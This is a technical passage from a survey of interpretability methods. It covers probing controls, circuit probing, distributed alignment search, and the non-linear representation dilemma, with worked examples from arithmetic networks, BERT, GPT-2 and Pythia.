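Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) found in *CircuitTree* that simply combining circuits also worked badly in HuBERT, a speech model. Denser circuits dominated sparser ones, and a weight that helped one circuit could harm another. Their method rescales the circuits and merges them one weight matrix at a time, rejecting any merge that lowers a circuit's score on a measure of accuracy by more than 0.02. With 39 circuits for single vowels and consonants merged into two modules, the system identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately. The system uses another circuit to determine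 whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and a fixed template to put the two sounds together. The experiment shows that circuits can share weights with little loss of accuracy, but it does not show that HuBERT itself recognises syllables in these steps.

Most of the controls in the string study test the search method. The method recovered every neuron of the known circuits in four networks compiled with Tracr, although such networks mostly lack the interactions that make circuits hard to find in trained networks. Five runs with different random seeds also produced identical prepend circuits.

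The choice of ablation mattered much more. When Mondorf and colleagues set switched-off neurons to zero instead of their average value, they got a different copy circuit, and only 19% of the neurons in either version were in both. By the same measure, the original copy circuit overlapped 34% with the reverse circuit. The ablation method may therefore strongly affect which neurons are included in a circuit, even one that passes the faithfulness test, so it is risky to infer from shared neurons that one operation uses another.

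### The same operation in different weights

Even a correct circuit for the standalone question may not be the one the network uses in the larger task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to take four numbers and output a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They then trained a mask to select the weights needed for the first sum. With only those weights, accuracy was 100% on the first sum but 1% on the second. When they instead removed those weights from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second, so the network had learned the same addition twice, in separate weights.

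Csordás and colleagues found that whether two computations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they performed the same operation. This is a problem for the standalone approach. Making a step its own task changes where its result has to go, so the network may compute it with different weights.

Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues comes closer to comparing a step alone with the same step in a larger task. They first trained a network on the full range of commands in SCAN, a dataset in which commands such as "jump twice" are translated into sequences of actions. They then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appears only by itself, while other verbs also appear in combinations. With only the weights that the mask kept, the network did much worse on combinations that included "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of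 the final-layer weights for the jump action. So the weights used for "jump" alone and for combining other verbs were not enough to translate commands such as "jump twice".

A network might also skip the step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested language models on questions such as when the author of a given book was born. The models sometimes worked out the author first, and sometimes gave the birth year with no readily detectable sign of having done so. So a model that can name the author when asked may not work out the author when asked for the birth year.

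The best check is to ablate the standalone circuit while the network performs the larger task, as Lepori and colleagues did. If accuracy on that task doesn't drop, the task probably doesn't depend on the circuit, unless other parts of the network have compensated. A drop is harder to interpret, because the circuit may share parts with whatever the network actually uses. Suppose a network computes a² − b² by squaring each number and subtracting, and training a mask on a + b produces an adder made from the parts that carry a and b. Removing those parts would ruin the answer to a² − b², even though the network never adds a to b.

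Lepori and colleagues could partly deal with this by comparing the damage to two checks, because an image can fail one and pass the other. That comparison isn't possible for the sum and difference of a and b, because both depend on the same two inputs and the final answer needs both. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* instead trains masks on labels for the internal variable, so the network never has to output that variable.

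## Labelling a guessed variable: circuit probing in arithmetic and grammar

Someone who suspects that a network computes a + b can calculate a + b for every input and use the results to label the network's activations. Ordinary probes use such labels to check whether the activations contain a variable, but they often find variables that the network never uses. Circuit probing, which Lepori, Serre and Pavlick proposed in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), uses the labels to search for the weights that compute the variable.

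### What a probe can read

A linear probe multiplies the entries of an activation by learned weights, adds the products to get a score for each label, and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. Either way, the researcher trains the probe and keeps the original network fixed. If the probe predicts the variable on new inputs, the activations contain enough information to compute it. But the original network may never compute the variable, or may compute it and not use it.

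A network that computes a² + b modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113) from inputs a and b needs b but not b². Each of the 113 possible values of b may still leave its own pattern in the activations, and a probe trained to predict b² modulo 113 can then learn a lookup table from patterns to answers. It would map the patterns for 5 and 108 to 25, for example, because 5² = 25 and 108² = 11,664 both leave a remainder of 25. The probe would score 100% even though the network never squares b.

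Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking how well the same probe learns nonsense. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model:

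| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real labels, but the nonlinear one can memorise almost any labelling of the words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its own method was the least selective by this measure and the most selective by another test. In the arithmetic example, a related problem arises if the activations identify both a and b, because a probe could then learn random labels for either number as easily as its square. Selectivity would be about zero for both a², which the network needs, and b², which it doesn't.

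Researchers still use such controls, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

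Probe accuracy is also weak evidence of where a step takes place. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) describes a network trained one layer at a time on modular sums, so that the location of each intermediate value was known. A linear probe read the values perfectly at those locations, but also at 21 other points in the network. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that turns data into formulas, compared probes on components inside and outside the transformer's circuits. Accuracy was usually higher inside, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

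Even when the network does use the variable, a probe can pick the wrong direction for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for linear probes that predict a number, such as a birth year. They divide the activations into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

The covariance measures how closely the activation along that direction follows the variable, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 2, while another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.49 and 0.01.

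Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They copied one person's activation value along the probe's direction to another person's activations and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. Without a penalty, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalty reduced it to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from the results of such interventions, reached 6.4. Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. In a toy transformer, the probe without a penalty predicted held-out data better than the penalised one, yet changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output.

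### Erasing the variable

If the network needs a variable, erasing it from the activations should harm the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. Their procedure trains a linear probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT normally guesses about 57% of the hidden words correctly. Erasing four properties of the words had these effects:

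| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasing | Words correct after erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 84% | 33% | 55% |
| Start of a phrase | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| Type of named entity | 91% | 48% | 57% |
| Grammatical relation | 71% | 5% | 5% |

Probes read parts of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but of the two, only erasing parts of speech did much damage to BERT's guesses of hidden words. The last row shows a weakness of the method. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing so many directions that removing random ones did just as much damage, so the experiment can't show whether BERT uses these relations to guess hidden words.

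Later methods erase more precisely. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a variable in one step. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that this method and a simpler one, mean projection, did better on the controls than the original procedure. In two of three cases, removing random directions had done more damage than the original procedure.

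*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes judging any such edit by whether it completely changes or removes the chosen property and whether it leaves other properties alone. The study measures both with further probes, so the check depends on the kind of tool whose reliability is in doubt.

Precise erasure doesn't solve the problem with b², though. A linear probe can decode b² from the identity of b, so erasing everything the probe could use also damages b, which the network needs. The output then gets worse, which makes b² look important even if the network doesn't use it.

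### From reading a variable to finding its weights

Circuit probing limits what the search can add. It can only switch off parts of the network, so any computation it finds has to come from the network's own weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Guess a variable and calculate its value for every input.
2. Choose one attention or MLP block and freeze all the network's weights.
3. Give each neuron in the block a switch (here a neuron is one column of a weight matrix, in attention blocks as well as MLPs). Train the switches with continuous sparsification, the method used in *Break It Down*, so that the block adds similar vectors to the residual stream for inputs with the same label and different vectors for inputs with different labels.
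4. Test whether the outputs of the remaining neurons reveal the label on new inputs.
5. Switch those neurons off in the full network, leave the others on, and see what happens to its answers.

The training in step 3 minimises the soft nearest neighbours loss plus a penalty for size:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k) ] + λ · (number of neurons kept).

N is the number of inputs in the batch. For each input i, the sum over j covers the other inputs with the same label as i, and the sum over k covers all the other inputs. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

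Suppose a batch has two sentences with singular subjects and two with plural subjects. If all four outputs are equally similar, the fraction in brackets is 1/3 for each sentence. If the singular outputs point one way and the plural outputs point the opposite way, the fraction rises to e / (e + 2/e), or about 0.79. Because of the minus sign, a larger fraction gives a lower loss.

The test in step 4 is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores the block's output for one random example of each label, then gives every new input the label of the closest stored output. With so few examples, it can't learn a lookup table. For squares modulo 113, the numbers 5 and 108 share the label 25, but only one of them can be the stored example. If the block's output only encodes which number it was given, the classifier labels the stored number correctly and the other one incorrectly, so its accuracy is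 about 50%. A higher score requires similar outputs for pairs like 5 and 108.

### Squares and shared steps in arithmetic

The first experiment tested whether a network trained on a² − b², here modulo 113, squares first or factors first. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 60% of all pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They then searched its attention block for the steps of both algorithms:

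| Variable | Circuit probing | Linear probe | Network accuracy without the circuit | Network accuracy after LEACE erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 100% | 35.3% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 100% | 35.2% |

The searches for a + b and a − b returned no neurons, so removing these empty circuits changed nothing. Distributed alignment search also found the squares and not the sum or difference. The results of further training were consistent with this, since the network learned to output a² faster than an untrained network did, but learned a + b more slowly.

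The evidence for squaring is strong here mainly because several methods agree. The ablation result alone is weak evidence, because each circuit contained about 53% of the parameters, and removing half of an attention block might ruin the arithmetic whatever that half computed. Lepori and colleagues report no comparison with random circuits of the same size for this network.

Ordinary probes also gave the right answer, probably because of the choice of variables. A probe can look up b² by identifying b alone, but a + b depends on both numbers, and a linear probe can't build a table of sums from separate encodings of a and b.

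The second experiment asked whether two tasks share a step. A token at the start of the input told the network which task to do. In task 1, the answer depended on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31. In task 2, it depended on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. Circuit probing and linear probes found the variables that each task needed and not the irrelevant one, while nonlinear probes found all three. Removing the circuits gave these results:

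| Circuit removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a modulo 29, found using task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a modulo 29, found using task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b modulo 31, needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c modulo 23, needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The network seems to compute a modulo 29 with the same weights in both tasks. The other two steps are only partly separate, since removing either one left accuracy at only 28.1% or 48% on the task that didn't need it. To get even this much separation, Lepori and colleagues had to remove weights only from the matrix that prepares the heads' inputs, where the circuits for b and c mostly differed. The two circuits overlapped almost completely in the attention block's output matrix. LEACE erasure showed no separation, because erasing any of the variables left accuracy on both tasks below 5%.

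The third experiment followed a network as it learned a² + b modulo 113. The network memorised its training examples early but learned to handle new pairs much later, reaching near-perfect accuracy on them by epoch 17,500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Circuit probing's accuracy for a² rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, when accuracy on new pairs was only beginning to climb quickly. Linear and nonlinear probes could recover a² almost perfectly from near the start, before the network had learned to compute it.

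This gradual rise suggests that the mask finds a computation the network has learned rather than creating one. In *Break It Down*, masks trained on random networks found subnetworks that could perform a step, but here the mask could not produce a² from a barely trained network. The clustering loss alone doesn't explain circuit probing's success either, since linear probes trained with the same loss mostly did badly.

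In the trained network, circuit probing scored 54.9% for the unused b², close to the 50% expected from identifying b alone, while linear and nonlinear probes scored 100%. But removing the circuit that the search returned for b² destroyed the network's accuracy, just as removing the a² circuit did. Lepori and colleagues argue that the low score shows the circuit doesn't compute b², so the effect of removing it is hard to predict. Therefore, only the classifier's score distinguished a² from b².

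### Subject number in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues searched pretrained language models for circuits that compute the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. After "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", the next verb should be "are", even though the nearest noun, "driver", is singular. They labelled 2,000 such sentence openings as singular or plural and trained masks at the last word to find the circuits. They then removed each circuit and tested whether the model still preferred the right verb.

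This time the classifier didn't identify the location, because most attention blocks in GPT-2 Small could sort the sentences correctly with a suitable mask. Ablation did. Removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block reduced performance the most, both on sentences like those used in training and on sentences with a second, distracting noun. Removing the same number of other neurons at random did not reduce performance. Linear probes didn't single out layer 6, because they could decode grammatical number almost perfectly from early in the network onwards.

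Removing the circuit did fairly specific damage. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", "are" and "have" dropped out of the model's most likely next words and "is" appeared, but the list still consisted of plausible continuations. Another search found a circuit in the first MLP block that handled an earlier step, computing whether an individual noun was singular or plural. Removing it reduced agreement accuracy almost to chance.

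The attention block in layer 6 also held a circuit for reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves" in "the consultants injured themselves". The two circuits had few weights in common, although both tasks depend on whether an earlier noun is plural. By contrast, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report that in seven open-weight models, the units that respond most to different types of agreement overlap.

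However, Kryvosheieva and colleagues picked out the units that respond most to each of 67 English constructions, instead of training a mask. In *Break It Down*, repeated searches for the same variable sometimes found quite different weights, so a small overlap between two masks doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms.

In the larger GPT-2 Medium, circuit probing traced reflexive pronouns to the attention block of layer 7 but found no circuit whose removal substantially harmed subject–verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may each compute the subject's number. Because the method searches one block at a time, the model could still get the number from another block after each ablation. They warn that circuit probing can provide evidence that a network performs a computation, but not that it doesn't.

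Later work also complicates the earlier findings for GPT-2 Small. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studied four attention heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject, one of them in layer 6. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend to a distracting noun instead. In "The flower by the bed is", for example, the model should then prefer a word that describes the bed. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the true subject as the subject and 0 means it treats the distractor as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This effect was not significantly larger than for random heads, although a measure based on all possible next words did show a significant difference.

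This shows that a head can track subjects closely without controlling how the model interprets the sentence. It doesn't directly contradict the layer 6 result, because Timkey and Linzen tested the words after the verb, while Lepori and colleagues tested the choice of verb.

Subject number is also easier to find than most internal steps because the output nearly reveals it. A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" has usually treated the subject as plural. Researchers can therefore trace subject number back from the output without labelling any activations. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this in Pythia-1B with a gradient method, starting from the difference in log probability between the two verbs. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal, and checked this by ablation and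 by swapping activations between singular and plural sentences. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) had earlier found a head in another model that writes the subject's number along a single direction.

### Removing a variable without being able to change it

Circuit probing can ablate (remove) a step but can't give it a different value. Lepori and colleagues explain that several circuits contribute to a block's output, and nobody knows how those contributions combine. They therefore can't replace the a² of one input with the a² of another and check that the answer changes as the formula predicts. Ablation shows only that the answer gets worse, which can happen for many reasons, as with the b² circuit.

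Later benchmarks made the swap the standard test. In the internal-variables part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a method must locate a named variable, and its score depends on whether changing the variable there changes the model's behaviour as expected. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, did no better than plain neurons. In the contest that followed, Arad and colleagues report substantial improvements from methods that transform the activations nonlinearly before looking for the variable.

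*From Directions to Regions* (2026) also uses a trained mask on this benchmark. It first divides the activations into components without using labels, then trains a sparse mask to select the ones that match the named variable. Because the mask selects parts of the activations instead of weights, researchers can swap those parts between inputs, but they still have to name the variable before the search begins.

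## Testing a guessed algorithm by swapping activations

A researcher who can write down the whole algorithm that a network might be using can predict how the final answer should change if one internal variable took a different value. This predicted answer can replace the missing target. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS needs no labels for the activations because it compares only final answers.

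### A swap on the equality task

The main test case is the hierarchical equality task. A network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to work out

(w = x) = (y = z).

The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether w equals x, checks whether y equals z, and compares the results. The two checks are the suspected sub-computations.

Testing for the check on w and x takes two inputs. The network runs on the base input, and the source input supplies the value to copy in:

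| | w = x | y = z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, B, C, C | false | true | false |
| Source: D, D, E, F | true | false | false |
| Base, with "w = x" taken from the source | true | true | true |

The algorithm answers false on both inputs and true after the swap. If the network works the same way, copying the right part of its activations from the source run into the base run should make it answer true. Copying the final answer wouldn't do this, because that answer is false in both runs.

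The algorithm alone determines the bottom row, so a computer can generate as many such examples as training requires. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 for each algorithm they tested. The search must then find the right part of the activations.

### Why the search uses a rotation

Earlier swap tests, known as interchange interventions, copied whole neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and the right choice may not exist, because a network can spread a variable over neurons that also carry other things. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it has two neurons:

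h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's p should change the answer to true. Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94. Both sums are below 1.8, so neither neuron holds p.

But h₁ and h₂ are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Swapping the p coordinate and undoing that rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs true.

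DAS learns the rotation. Let h_b and h_s be the activations of the base and source runs at a chosen layer, and let R be a rotation matrix. The swapped activation is

h* = R⁻¹( P₀ R h_b + P₁ R h_s ).

P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, while P₀ does the opposite. The network then carries on from h* as normal. Swapping a second variable from another source adds one more term of the same kind. Training adjusts R to minimise

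loss = −Σ log p(y* | h*),

where y* is the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap, p is the probability that the network assigns to it, and the sum covers the training examples. The network's weights stay frozen. Because the loss depends on the network's output, backpropagation has a number to start from, even though nobody knows where the variable is.

The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. Later versions automate parts of this. Boundless DAS learns the number of coordinates, and HyperDAS uses another network to search for the variable's location.

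The score is interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = swaps after which the network answers y* / all swaps tested.

If every swap in the network has the same effect as the matching swap in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct when someone changes its variables. A lower IIA means the description is only approximately right.

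### What DAS found

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly, including on new inputs. They then tested three algorithms. One uses both checks, another uses only the check on w and x, and the last simply carries w forward and does all the work at the end. All three always give the right answer, so only a swap can tell them apart. These are the best scores for each, where 0.50 is roughly chance:

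| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Swapping whole neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = x and y = z | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| w = x | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network appears to make both checks by the first layer, in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. The scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the training examples. But a later replication found the same pattern for rotations on held-out inputs.

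The coordinates that DAS found could get a perfect score even if they held the objects w and x themselves, rather than whether w = x. The swap would then replace A and B with D and D, and later layers would compare them and reach the predicted answer. To test for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside these coordinates to look for the identity of w. It scored 0.51, about chance, so they concluded that the coordinates hold the result of the comparison.

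The same check had a different outcome in a language model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for negation. The algorithm reached an IIA of 100% at layer 9. But a second rotation, inside the coordinates for the relation between the words, found the identity of a word with 98% accuracy. So BERT was storing the two words there and, despite the perfect IIA, may not yet have worked out how they were related.

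Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained equality networks, which answer at chance. In small networks, no rotation could raise the IIA. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers of the input, the IIA rose because the search had more random structure to exploit. They took the result as reassurance that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in the larger networks also shows that a high IIA can come partly from the search.

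### When the map does the computing

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Any invertible function φ could translate the activations into coordinates and back:

h* = φ⁻¹( P₀ φ(h_b) + P₁ φ(h_s) ).

Geiger and colleagues chose rotations partly because other maps are hard to train, and they expected non-linear ones to be unnecessary. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

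- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could write them in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
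- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights has probability 1 of satisfying the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. In a trained equality network, they checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. The assumption that every answer is reachable can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though other work suggests it usually holds in practice.

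The proof builds φ as a codebook. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input, and φ can write a code for that input into every coordinate. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Call the base from the equality example input 1 and the source input 2, and use three coordinates, for "w = x", "y = z" and the spare neuron:

| Run | Coordinates |
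|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 1) |
| Source | (2, 2, 2) |
| Base, with "w = x" swapped | (2, 1, 1) |

The mixture (2, 1, 1) never occurs in a normal run, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation. According to the codebook, the mixture takes "w = x" from input 2 and "y = z" from input 1. Both are true for those inputs, so the algorithm would answer true. The proof therefore uses an activation from which the network also answers true, and matches the algorithm's answer for every other mixture in the same way. It repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to pass on the information that later layers need.

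Every swap now has the predicted effect, but only because φ computes the answer and selects a matching activation. In a normal run φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, so the network must compute the answer without φ. This is why the proof assumes the network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but with no limit on the maps, they will find every algorithm in every network.

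### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made from reversible networks, in which every layer can be undone exactly. In the trained equality network, these maps scored close to 100% at every layer for both algorithms that include the check on w and x. Scores for the same algorithms fell sharply by the third layer when the maps were rotations. So the evidence that the checks are in the first layer depends on the choice of map.

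The most complex maps also reached more than 80% in equality networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

The trained maps fell well short of what the theorem allows. For the algorithm that carries w forward, every type of map stayed at about 50% accuracy. The non-linear map didn't get above 55% even on the 1.28 million examples it was trained on. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it got more than 99% of them right. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to learn the full codebook.

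Their other experiments used Pythia language models on the IOI task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The answer is the other person. Models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights, reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were random. After training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task, and their IIA had fallen.

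The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000. How well a map scored before then depended on how complex it was:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
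| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. They can probably still pass because a swap test scores the network on mixtures of two runs, where the map itself can supply the answer. A network can therefore have an IIA of 100% even if it can't do the task.

### Several circuits and several algorithms

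Restricting the map wouldn't guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. It compared a "where-then-what" search, which finds a circuit and then interprets it, with a "what-then-where" search, which starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the activations, as DAS does.

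Méloux and colleagues found that neither searching for circuits nor testing guessed algorithms gave a unique explanation of a network. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of the network's activations. The problem remained in larger networks and under different training conditions.

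XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, shows how such ambiguity can arise. Suppose a network computes A = "p or q" and B = "p and q". Its last step could be "A and not B" or "A differs from B". These give different results only when A is false and B is true. No input produces that case, because B can't be true unless A is, but copying B from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) does. The network should then output false if its last step is "A and not B", and true if it is "A differs from B". Swaps can therefore rule out some explanations that ordinary inputs can't, but more than one still remained in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

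Without swaps, there are more candidates to choose from. In 2026, researchers listed the subcircuits of an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several subcircuits gave the right output on all four inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Choosing the smallest didn't narrow them to one, because different subcircuits could have the same number of edges. Adding noise to the inputs, or replacing a 1 with a 10, didn't clearly separate the two leading candidates. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one candidate did better on noisy inputs and another on inputs far outside the usual range.

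*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* says that the conditions that produce such equivalent circuits are poorly understood. It varies the architecture and training of small networks to look for those conditions.

### Swaps that open an unused route

A swap can also succeed by making the network do something it never does in a normal run. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this problem, the subspace patching illusion, in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, changing a subspace can alter the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable.

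It can happen with an ordinary rotation. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" using

m = 4c + 8h₂,

where a positive m means "is". Some component c carries the subject's number, +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Another component has two entries. Its h₁ is also +1 or −1 to match the subject, but nothing downstream reads it. Its h₂ is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed.

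Take a plural base, with c = −1 and (h₁, h₂) = (−1, 0), so that m = −4. In the singular source, (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0). These are the results of three swaps in the second component:

| What is swapped | (h₁, h₂) after the swap | m | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | −4 | are |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | −4 | are |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 | is |

The diagonal swap moves the base by (1, 1). Part of that change is in h₂, which activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The swap works just as well from singular to plural, so DAS could score 100% on a component that contributes nothing to the model's normal choice of verb. Comparing h* with ordinary activations would reveal the problem here, since h₂ is never 1 in a normal run. The problem would be harder to detect in a real network with hundreds of dimensions.

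Wu, Geiger and others replied that such illusions may be artefacts of how particular experiments were evaluated, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of a cause. (Geiger also co-wrote the original DAS paper and the criticism.) If a cause is anything whose change reliably alters the output, the diagonal direction qualifies. That definition may be enough for controlling a model, but not for finding a sub-computation, which has to be a step the network takes when nobody interferes.

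### What the possible safeguards assume

One could respond to Sutter and colleagues' result by allowing only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. If it doesn't, a low score is only weak evidence that the network doesn't compute the variable. The assumption has some support, since the linear map's score in the largest Pythia model rose with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that this might incline one towards the linear view, but that they can't formally justify the inference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may have performed part of the computation themselves.

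There is evidence that some networks, particularly recurrent ones, store information non-linearly. However, a curved representation is not always a counterexample to linear storage. For example, if a network represents the weekdays as points on a circle, a swap that uses a rotation can still exchange the whole plane containing that circle.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs assumes that a map which does the computing itself will fail on them. This held for IOI, where the map's IIA was low on sentences with names absent from its training data, so it had learned something specific to the familiar names. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors and the test inputs were new, but the maps still scored more than 80% on untrained networks, perhaps because they had learned to compare vectors in general. New inputs can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but not that it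 has learned the algorithm.

A third option is to limit how complex the map can be. This assumes that reading the variable from a network that has computed it takes a simpler map than computing it from the inputs. The results for the largest Pythia model fit this assumption, because maps with one or two layers needed a trained model to succeed and the eight-layer map didn't. But no principle determines where to set the limit. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. The proposals included Hewitt and Liang's random labels, which others have since adapted to swap tests, and explicit trade-offs between accuracy and complexity.

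In practice, researchers could set the limit by running each map on an untrained copy of the network as well and distrusting any that does well there. This control would flag the eight-layer map but not the subspace patching illusion, which can depend on routes that exist only in the trained network.

The dilemma also affects the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Non-linear methods raised its scores for finding named variables, but the scores alone don't show whether these methods located the variables more accurately or their maps did more of the computing.

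## Looking for the unspoken middle answer in two-step questions

Sometimes the result of an intermediate step is a word that anyone can look up. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a language model might first identify John Lennon as the performer. His name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a researcher can find it in an encyclopedia, and the model's vocabulary has tokens for it. The researcher can therefore search the activations for Lennon directly, without training a mask or writing out a whole algorithm.

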